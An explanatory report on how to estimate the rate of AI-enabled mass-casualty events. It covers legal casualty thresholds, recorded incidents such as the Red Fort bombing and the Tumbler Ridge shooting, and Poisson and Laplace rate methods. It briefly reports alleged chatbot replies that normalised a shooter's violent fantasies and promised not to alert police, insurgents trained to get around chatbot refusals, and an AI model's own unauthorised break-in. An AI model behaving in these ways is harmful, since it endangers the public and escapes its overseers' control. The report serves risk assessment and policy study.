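# How often AI-enabled mass-casualty events happen: estimating a rate from few cases and deciding how much attention it deserves

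## What is being counted, and what a base rate is

An AI-enabled mass-casualty event is a single event that kills or seriously injures many people and that would not have happened, or would have done much less harm, without artificial intelligence. A chemical attack by someone who could not have carried it out without a chatbot would count. An air strike on a target that software picked wrongly might also count, as might the failure of an AI system that nobody was supervising. Legislators in California and New York have written laws with such events in mind, and the largest AI companies publish plans for preventing them. It is hard to estimate how often these events happen because there are few cases and people disagree about which ones to include. Much of that disagreement is about definitions and can be resolved before anyone looks at the evidence.

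### Events divided by exposure

A base rate is how often a defined kind of event has happened per unit of exposure, before considering the details of the present case. Exposure is the denominator, such as years, people multiplied by years, or the number of AI users. The count of events comes from a reference class, the set of past cases chosen as relevant. Somebody estimating the rate of AI-assisted poisonings might choose all poisonings in which the attacker used AI, all chemical attacks since 1970, or all attempts at mass murder. These classes give very different rates, and choosing among them takes more than arithmetic.

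Aviation shows how much the choice of exposure matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for 114,155 years to reach a billion. But a fleet that always has 10,000 aircraft in the air accumulates 10,000 aircraft-years every calendar year, and at the limit it would have such a failure about every eleven years. Similarly, one AI-enabled event a year among 500 million users is also one event per 500 million user-years. An emergency planner needs the yearly count, while the rate per user-year is the figure to quote about the average user. If the number of users doubles and the rate per user stays the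 same, the yearly count doubles.

People often confuse four quantities when discussing how frequent such events are. The rate, usually written λ, is the number of events per year. The return period is the average time between events, 1/λ, so "one every five years" is a rate of 0.2 a year. The annual probability is the chance of at least one event in a given year. If events arrive independently and at a steady rate, it equals 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. When the rate is small, the annual probability is nearly equal to it, so confusing the two makes little difference, but only the rate can exceed 1. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths a year, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In the simplest case, this is the rate multiplied by the average deaths per event. Three invented kinds of event show how much these quantities can differ.

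| Kind of event | Rate per year | Return period | Annual probability | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 2 | 6 months | 86% | 10 | 20 |
| Middling | 0.2 | 5 years | 18% | 60 | 12 |
| Vast and very rare | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Most people would never see the event in the bottom row, yet it accounts for 97% of the expected deaths. A distribution of event sizes has a heavy tail when a few very large events account for much of the total harm, and the number of events is then a poor guide to expected deaths. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the risk is large, because one looks at the return period and the other at the last column. A return period is an average, and the actual gaps between events vary. At a rate of 0.2 a year, the return period is five years,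 but the chance of five years with no event is about 37%.

Murray and colleagues calculate risk from the same parts. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm if it does. The product of the first two is the rate. For example, if there are forty attempts a year and one in 200 succeeds, the rate is 0.2 events a year. Multiplying the rate by the harm per event gives the expected harm.

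Some of the rates people cite are assumed rather than counted. An assumed frequency is a rate adopted as a premise ("suppose there is one such attack every five years") to see what would follow. This is fine as long as people who repeat the number also say that it was assumed. A rate estimated from data should come with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model and the evidence. An assumed frequency has no such range because nobody estimated it. Forecasts fall somewhere between the two, since they are judgments that can later be scored. Much of the interest in them is in the forecasts of superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record on earlier questions.

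### Where to draw the casualty line

A mass-casualty event is one that kills or seriously injures more people than a stated threshold, so the estimated rate depends on the threshold chosen. In a hypothetical record, ten events in ten years cause 12, 14, 20, 25, 30, 45, 60, 80, 130 and 2,000 casualties. The rate is 1 a year for events with more than 10 casualties, 0.4 for more than 50, 0.2 for more than 100, and 0.1 for more than 1,000. The same record gives rates that differ by up to a factor of ten.

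The thresholds in actual use vary at least that widely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting the act into practice. The act concerns a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording, down to "more than fifty people". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes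 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The drafting history shows no scientific basis for the threshold of 50. An analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold as more than 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compares the two laws, reports that New York's earlier version also used 100. It shortens the California threshold to "50+ deaths", which leaves out serious injuries. This omission affects the count, because an attack that kills 12 people and seriously injures 60 exceeds the statutory threshold but falls far below 50 deaths.

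OpenAI made a similar choice, deliberately or not, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is intended to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, and does not mention injuries there. OpenAI adds that its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does. In the April 2025 version, "severe harm" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.) Anthropic gives no number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives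 existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Someone who says that no AI catastrophe has ever happened, in Anthropic's sense, is therefore not contradicting someone who reports one in California's sense. Under the statutes, a billion dollars of damage is enough by itself, so a tally of qualifying incidents could include some in which nobody was hurt. Both laws also look at single incidents, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not match estimates of cybercrime losses, which are yearly totals. The single-incident rule also affects how deaths are counted. A faulty system that contributed to one death in each of 200 hospitals would do more harm than most mass-casualty events, but whether it had caused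 one would depend on whether those deaths counted as a single incident.

### What AI has to have done

The second definition concerns AI's role. An event is AI-involved if someone used AI to prepare or carry it out, whether or not the AI made a difference. It is AI-enabled if it would not have happened, or would have been much less harmful, without AI. Investigators can often establish involvement from a chat log or a seized laptop, but such records alone can't establish enablement, which depends on what would have happened without AI.

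Suppose a certain kind of attack would happen five times a century without AI and happens eight times with it. Suppose also that every attacker now uses a chatbot. Then all eight attacks involve AI, but only three are additional, and examining each case may not reveal which three. As AI use becomes universal, the rate of AI-involved attacks approaches the rate of all attacks, so it would rise even if AI helped no attackers.

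Researchers deal with this by estimating a difference. Anterola and colleagues model the expected yearly harm along one pathway of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then add up the differences over all pathways. AI can add to the harm by increasing the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, or the severity of the consequences. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Murray and colleagues call the harm without AI the "baseline risk", which is easy to confuse with a base rate, a summary of what has happened. Baseline risk is an estimate for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, a situation that is becoming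 less common.

"The tools they would otherwise have" also needs a definition, and the companies use different years for it. To judge whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 model could already have given would count as a difference from the 2021 baseline but not from the 2023 one. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks specifies a comparison "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two cyber thresholds specify no comparison.

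The California and New York laws use a test between involvement and enablement. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which means more than being present but less than being indispensable. Both laws exclude risk from information that was publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion only roughly accounts for what the attacker could have done without the model, because an attacker may need help understanding public information.

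### Three routes to mass casualties

AI can contribute to mass deaths through deliberate misuse, when someone uses an AI system to help attack others; through military use, when armed forces rely on AI to choose or strike targets; or through failure, when an AI system does something its operators did not intend. Each has its own natural measure of exposure, which is the denominator of the rate. For misuse, it is the number of people with both the wish to attack and access to AI, multiplied by years. For military use, it is something like the number of strikes, or the months of war in which forces rely on such systems. For failure, it is hours of operation, as with aircraft.

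Pooling the routes can give a misleading rate. Imagine ten years with one misuse attack, one lethal failure and eight mistaken strikes, all eight during a single war that lasted eighteen months. The average is one event a year, but the rate was about 0.2 a year in peacetime and above five during the war. The average matches neither period, and using it as a forecast would amount to guessing whether another war is coming. The routes can still be added together at the end, as long as the total is reported with its parts. Murray and colleagues recommend a separate model for each scenario, distinguished by actor, target and means, before calculating any total.

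The statutory definitions do not follow these three routes, and any future official count based on them will leave out some mass-casualty events involving AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only if the model provided expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a man plans a shooting with a chatbot and kills 60 people, the event involves AI but meets none of these conditions. Both definitions exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which removes most American military use. They would probably also exclude an ordinary malfunction, such as a dispatch system that sends ambulances to the wrong addresses. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first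 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a break-in by one of OpenAI's own models.

### What "widespread" can mean

People who call a risk of this kind "widespread" may mean at least three different things. They may mean that events are frequent, which is what the rate measures. They may mean that many people are able to cause one, or that many people and places could be harmed by one.

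Company frameworks are mostly about the second sense. OpenAI's tier for novices covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's corresponding threshold covers people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Murray and colleagues object that such frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself, and so leave out the behaviour of the people who might misuse it. The objection seems right about frequency, because the fact that a million people could do a terrible thing is a reason to worry but weak evidence about how many will.

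Engineered epidemics could be rare even if many people were able to cause one and, because infections spread, nearly everyone alive was exposed to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that AI put the means of starting an epidemic within reach of two million people, and that each had a one in 200 million chance of trying and succeeding in any given year. The rate would be 0.01 a year, or one epidemic a century on average. By contrast, mistaken air strikes in a war may happen every few weeks, but only a handful of armed forces can cause them and only the people living under the bombing are exposed.

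## Recorded incidents in which AI played a part

By early December 2026, the public record included a handful of attacks with more than ten casualties in which someone on the attackers' side had used AI. Apparently no court or official inquiry had found that any of these attacks depended on AI. The record also included a few dozen smaller attacks and foiled plots, an insurgency in Nigeria whose former members say they used chatbots routinely, and an air strike on an Iranian school in which AI's role is disputed. The number of mass-casualty events is zero, four or much higher, depending on which of these cases are counted.

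### Plots in Europe and North America

The most clearly bounded list comes from *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a paper by Thomas Renard and two colleagues for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. It covers terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request) had an operational use. It excludes propaganda, for which many extremists already use AI. The paper reports "at least eleven" plots and then analyses twelve. Both counts give a similar rate, 6.0 or 6.5 plots a year over the 22 months before publication in late October.

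These are plots, though, which can end in an arrest with nobody hurt. Renard and his colleagues open with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that the suspect had used AI in the possible planning, but most other details remain secret. Other plots involving AI ended in small-scale violence. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), and had also used AI to prepare for the attack, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). A month later police in New York arrested a man for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks. He claimed to have "used AI" to help make the device. GNET's researchers say AI's specific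 effect in such cases is difficult to determine.

ICCT's six plots a year are a small part of all extremist violence in these regions. Europol recorded 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, about half of them foiled or failed, with six people killed and no mass-casualty event (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). In the United States, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in the same year, with 50 people killed and 162 injured (ISD, 2026, *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*). ICCT's yearly figure is about 5% of these 119 incidents, though the comparison is rough because the three organisations define an incident differently and ICCT also covers Canada and European countries outside the EU. Even so, 5% looks too low for the share of plotters who used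 a chatbot, because about a third of the people arrested in the EU on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18, an age at which asking a chatbot is an ordinary way to look something up. The 5% is more plausibly the share of plots in which somebody found evidence of AI use and made it public.

Two other lists use similar rules. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, a Militant Wire article excerpted by Small Wars Journal, Broekaert and Webber (2025) draw on their own database of plots and attacks in 2025 whose perpetrators used AI for operational planning. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as avoiding detection, to produce pictures of the attack they planned, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise during the year. Some of it may have occurred because investigators had more reason in 2025 than in 2023 to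 search a suspect's phone for chat logs. Their database covers much of the same period as ICCT's, so the same case may well appear in both, and adding the totals would count it twice.

The London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tracks a broader set of public cases, those in which AI was an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. This includes attacks by gunmen with no political cause. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), its press release of July 1, reports more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools and "linked to more than 70 deaths", where "linked to" means only that AI was involved. The average is a little over two deaths a case, so most of the cases must have killed very few people or nobody.

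### Three attacks with more than ten casualties

On November 10, 2025, a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi. It killed 11 people besides the bomber and injured 29, according to the chargesheet that India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) filed six months later (The Week, 2026). Hospital sources put the death toll at 12 (News Central, *India Charges Ten Over 2025 Delhi Blast*, 2026). The NIA attributes the attack to the revived remnant of a group linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent.

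Investigators allege that one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, whom they call the group's "in-house engineer", used YouTube and ChatGPT to research rockets and improvised explosive devices (IEDs), and then built rocket devices that the group tested in a forest in Kashmir. The Deccan Chronicle's *NIA: Red Fort Terror Module Used AI To Make IEDs* (2026) and India TV (2026) both report this. The bomb that killed people was of a different design and exploded in a car hundreds of kilometres away. Wani allegedly supplied parts for that bomb too, but he had bought them from an online shop. Neither outlet specifically links ChatGPT to the car bomb, so AI's connection with the explosion is doubtful.

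The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. A photo caption in McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes the attack as "found to have received AI assistance", but no court has found this. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast*, the NIA's allegations are still subject to trial.

The second attack took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Canadian police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Some accounts put the death toll at nine because they include the attacker.

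Families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting who are suing OpenAI claim, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the shooter. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reports from the unredacted complaints that she described violent fantasies to ChatGPT, raised the possibility of attacks on other places, and asked how people online would see her after a mass shooting. ChatGPT allegedly treated the fantasies as normal in some replies and, in one, assured her that it would not call the police. In another, it allegedly told her that she was in effect arming herself and that this was dangerous. A lawyer for the plaintiffs goes further, describing "technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

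The plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by reporting her. They say the company's automated system flagged her account about eight months beforehand and a safety team recommended telling the police. They allege that the company's leaders overruled the team and closed the account, and that she then opened a new one. OpenAI disputes part of this, including one executive's alleged role. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police, DW reported.

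If the second claim is true, her use of a chatbot produced a warning that a paper diary would not have, but that doesn't make the shooting AI-enabled. The first claim could make it AI-enabled, but the chat logs alone can't settle that. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will look at AI's part in the events, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

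The third attack is a borderline case for a different reason. On New Year's Day 2025, a man inspired by the Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans and injured dozens. Broekaert and Clarke, in an article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, write that he had used smart glasses to scout the area. Smart glasses contain a camera, and recent models also have a built-in AI assistant. If he only filmed with them, a phone would have served him as well, and the attack involves AI about as much as one planned with a navigation app. The case has still become part of the political argument about AI. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that when the US House of Representatives passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in November 2025, a Louisiana politician cited the New Orleans attack in support of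 the act but blamed terrorist propaganda for the attack.

A looser rule would count the fire that destroyed much of Pacific Palisades, California, in January 2025. According to DW, the man suspected of starting it had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and had asked about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. It isn't clear that he did either to prepare for arson.

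### An insurgency that uses AI routinely

Lists of separate plots poorly describe an armed group that consults AI every week. The best evidence about such a group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* puts the number of interviews at 57, all face to face. Juelich conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

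Her interviewees said that both main factions had set up special units to query ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other commercial systems and pass the answers to commanders. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Foreign trainers, some linked to the Islamic State, taught selected commanders how to use the tools and get around refusals. The former members described using AI to identify captured weapons, make explosives more powerful, and plan and review raids. One fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and had since learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

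None of this comes with a casualty figure. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the group emerged in the early 2000s, most of them before these tools existed. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that attacks by the faction allied with the Islamic State rose 360%, from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, and that the 2025 attacks killed 384 people. The faction is known to use AI, but the use that Juelich's interviewees described dates mainly from 2024, before the increase, and an insurgency can grow for many other reasons, such as money, recruits or a weaker army. AI may have had a delayed effect, but these figures can't distinguish that from the other explanations.

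According to HSToday, Juelich does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or measure how much it improved the group's capabilities. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage from her study, which says that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as drone attacks on more than one site, that no single improvement would have allowed. This comes close to claiming that AI enabled attacks, but counting one as an event would require its date, place and toll, and a witness who knew what advice the commanders had received. Few lower-ranking fighters could provide that testimony, because they generally had no access to the tools.

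### The school in Minab

The deadliest recorded event was military. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

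Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Too little has been published to tell whether the strike was AI-enabled or only AI-involved. If an old file listed the school as a military building, and planners working without AI would have relied on the same file and struck it on the same day, then the children would have died anyway and the event was AI-involved at most. But a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If planners without AI could have handled only a fraction of them, and would have had time to check this one or heed the warnings, then the strike was AI-enabled, even if the software worked exactly as its makers intended.

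Palantir denies that its software was faulty, but even if that is true, AI could still have played a part. A human making the final decision doesn't rule this out either, since people also made the final decisions in New Delhi and Tumbler Ridge.

### The same events under four rules

The table applies four inclusion rules, from strict to loose, to the period from January 2025 to early December 2026. Each rule includes all the events from the rule above it. The first column of numbers includes all injuries, because published tolls rarely separate serious injuries from minor ones. The last column uses the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

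| Rule for including an event | Events that qualify | More than 10 killed or injured | More than 10 killed | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court or official inquiry has found that AI made the event possible or much more harmful | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone on the attackers' side had used a chatbot about weapons or violence | Red Fort, Tumbler Ridge | 2 | 1 | 0 |
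| An attacker had used any product with AI in it | The same, plus New Orleans | 3 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Anyone, armed forces included, had used AI in the operation | The same, plus Minab | 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

The uncertainty in the last column comes from New Orleans, which meets the legal threshold only if enough of the injured were seriously hurt. The number of deaths rises from none under the first rule to 19 under the second, 33 under the third and about 150 under the fourth. Minab accounts for nearly four-fifths of the deaths under the fourth rule, so anyone quoting a total of deaths from AI-involved events should say whether it includes war. California's statute excludes lawful federal activity, so it would probably leave Minab out.

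The zero in the top row means only that nobody has established that AI enabled any of the four events. Inquiries into three of them were unfinished or unpublished, and a coroner or court may never rule on what would have happened without AI, because they seldom have to answer that question. The count would probably still be zero even if AI had enabled one of the four.

The middle rows may be too low. Even if Tech Against Terrorism's tracker includes the Red Fort, Tumbler Ridge and New Orleans attacks, they account for only 33 of its more than 70 deaths. The rest come from other cases, one or two of which may have had more than ten casualties. A fifth rule could include every attack by a group known to use AI routinely, which would make all 92 of the Nigerian faction's attacks in 2025 candidates. Those attacks killed an average of about four people each, so many would fall below a threshold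 of ten deaths, but the few that passed it could easily outnumber all the events in the table. Four events in 23 months is about two a year, and statistical methods can estimate the range of true rates consistent with so small a count.

### Biases in the record

Secrecy lowers the count because security agencies often do not release information about how suspects used AI, as DW notes. The Montreal arrest is an example. Secrecy affects foiled plots most, since police can keep an arrest quiet for years but nobody can hide an explosion in the middle of Delhi. Lists of plots are therefore probably less complete than lists of mass-casualty attacks. Even when a large attack is public, the use of AI in it can stay hidden until investigators search the devices and someone publishes the results, which takes time. The NIA filed its chargesheet six months after the Red Fort explosion, and the details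 of Van Rootselaar's conversations became public about ten months after the shooting. Any count made today will therefore miss some cases from the past half-year or so.

Publicity, by contrast, can exaggerate AI's role. According to the 7,500-page Red Fort chargesheet, Wani consulted YouTube as well as ChatGPT, but the Deccan Chronicle's headline mentions only AI. Police can make an ordinary bomb plot sound new by mentioning a chatbot, and plaintiffs seeking damages from the chatbot's maker need to show that it mattered. The maker has an interest in showing that it didn't. These pressures mostly affect how many events the public associates with AI, and how strongly, but have little bearing on whether the AI made a difference.

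Geography may have the largest effect on which cases get recorded. ICCT limits its list to Europe and North America, where courts publish documents and reporters read them. Vision of Humanity puts deaths from terrorism in Nigeria in 2025 at 750, more than 13 times Europol's EU figure and ISD's US figure combined. Outsiders would know very little about AI's part in any of those deaths without one researcher's interviews. Other insurgencies may resemble Nigeria's. DW reports that some researchers believe al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify drones.

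Databases built from news have all of these biases and some of their own. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, which draws on two existing incident databases and hundreds of millions of news articles, mainly from 2022 to 2025. For most of the news sources, a program first extracts each article's main keywords and keeps the article if one of them matches a list of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then judges whether the article describes a risk from AI and whether it describes an actual event. An article counts as describing an event only if it identifies an actor, a type of incident and an AI system, and gives at least a time or a place. Finally, other software groups the articles that seem to be about the same event.

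Each of these steps can change a count of mass-casualty events. A long report on a bombing that mentions a chatbot in its last paragraph may fail at the first step, because no AI term is among its main keywords. The November 2025 reports of the Red Fort explosion would almost certainly have failed, since the allegation about ChatGPT came out the following May. At the last step, a wrong match merges two attacks into one, and a missed match counts one attack twice. An error of one matters far more when the true number is two or three than it does among thousands of deepfake frauds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases have persistent problems with uneven coverage, unclear boundaries between incidents and uncertain facts. Collecting more articles in more languages helps with uneven coverage, but only where reporters were present to write them.

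An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents shows why RiskNet's test for an actual event is useful. In July 2026 the monitor logged a general news story about extremists and chatbots as a single incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026). The automated explanation calls AI's role "pivotal" and cites deaths and material damage. But the entry covers a trend involving several groups, not one attack with a date and place, and calling AI pivotal goes beyond what Juelich claimed after 57 interviews. A rate calculated from such entries would largely measure how often journalists write about the subject.

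All these lists will probably grow. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks that involve AI, though he would not predict many more attacks because of it.

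## From a handful of events to a rate

With only four events in 23 months, the true rate could be well below 1 a year or above 5. Standard statistical methods for calculating such ranges require only a count, a measure of exposure and a few assumptions. The example below uses a four-year record because the public has had ChatGPT for about that long, since OpenAI released it in November 2022. It assumes zero, one or three events, because people who disagree about which cases to include could arrive at any of these counts.

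### The Poisson model

Imagine dividing each year into hours. An event is equally likely in every hour, and an event in one hour makes an event in any other neither more nor less likely. The number of events in T years then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. If the rate is λ events a year, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k ÷ k!

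Here λT is the expected number of events, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. At a rate of 0.2 a year, the expected number in four years is 0.8. The probability of no events is e^(−0.8), or 45%. The probability of exactly one is 0.8 times that, or 36%. The probability of exactly two is 14%, and the probability of three or more is about 5%.

The model assumes that the rate is constant and that events are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for attacks and wars, but their effect on the estimate is easier to see after working through the ideal case.

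### Zero, one and three events

In practice we know the count and want to estimate the rate, so we use the formula in reverse. The probability of four years without an event is e^(−4λ), which falls to 5% when 4λ is about 3, or λ is about 0.75 a year. At any higher rate, four years without an event would have less than a 5% chance of happening. This is the rule of three: after no events in T units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Doctors use it for drug trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the upper bound is 3/1,500, or one patient in 500.

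Four years without an event are compatible with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, or one event every 16 months. This upper bound is inversely proportional to the length of the record, so lowering it to 0.02 would take 150 years without an event. The bound also assumes that the record is complete. If investigators notice AI's part in only half the events, four years of records are equivalent to two years of complete ones, and the bound rises to 1.5 a year.

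When at least one event has occurred, the rate also has a lower limit. The usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. For one event in four years, the lower limit is the yearly rate λ at which the chance of one or more events is 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−4λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.006. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of one event or none is 2.5%, which is 1.4 per year. For three events in four years, the same method gives an interval of 0.15 to 2.2 per year.

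Statisticians call these intervals exact because they come directly from the Poisson formula. The textbook approximation (the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root) would give an impossible lower limit of −0.24 events a year for a single event in four years.

The upper limit of the interval for the rate is about 220 times the lower limit after one event, and 14 times after three. It would take about 35 events to reduce that ratio to two. For the four AI-involved events recorded between January 2025 and early December 2026, the interval is 0.57 to 5.3 a year. If none of them was AI-enabled, the upper bound on the rate of AI-enabled events is about 1.6 a year, by the rule of three.

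The 95% in these intervals describes the method. Someone who used it on many records would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time. A range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, given the record, is instead called a credible interval. Calculating one requires a prior, which is a view of which rates were plausible before looking at the record.

### Laplace's rule

An early method of this kind is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. If an event has occurred in S out of N trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year is a trial, four years without an event give a 1/6 (17%) chance of an event in the fifth. If one of the four years had an event, the chance is 33%, and if three did, it is 67%.

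The answer depends on what counts as a trial, though, and time has no natural division into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. The first treats the decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The second treats each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%. Similarly, our four years without an event imply a 33% chance of one in the next four if the whole period is one trial, 44% if each year is a trial and 49% if each month is, although the evidence is the same.

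Sevilla and Erdil solve this by letting the trials become infinitely short. If S events happened in the past T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1). After four years with zero, one or three events, the chance of at least one in the fifth year is 20%, 36% or 59%, respectively. These figures are the same whether time is measured in days or decades.

This removes the arbitrary unit but keeps the imaginary success, which Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge makes the rule's estimates too high when there was already good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection with two examples. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within a year of a second country acquiring nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London office tower newly finished in 2003,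 would collapse in its first year. People who knew about wars or buildings would have rejected both numbers. The essay suggests adding M further quiet years to the denominator, making it N + M + 2, and choosing M from relevant reference classes, or from common sense if there are none. With M at 50, four quiet years give a 1/56 chance of an event in the fifth, or 1.8%, where Laplace's rule gives 17%.

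The objection applies to AI-enabled attacks. Mass-casualty attacks were uncommon before chatbots, and an estimate should use that evidence. But the answer then depends largely on M, so most of the argument should be about M.

### Updating a prior

A more general method expresses the prior as a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two parameters, a and b. The first works roughly like a count of earlier events, and the second like a number of earlier years. After k events in T years, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + T. The estimated rate is the average of the new distribution, (a + k)/(b + T).

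The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior for people who want to assume as little as possible. For a Poisson rate, it sets a to 1/2 and b to 0. His method has the advantage of leading to the same conclusions whether it is applied to the rate or to the return period. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, sets a to 1 and b to 0 and leads to Sevilla and Erdil's formula. A sceptic might instead set a to 1 and b to 50, as if one event had already occurred in 50 years of observation.

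The table shows the estimated yearly rate under each prior, with its 95% credible interval in brackets. The second column repeats the intervals calculated from the count alone. Its top entry is the rule-of-three bound, which is one-sided and puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end.

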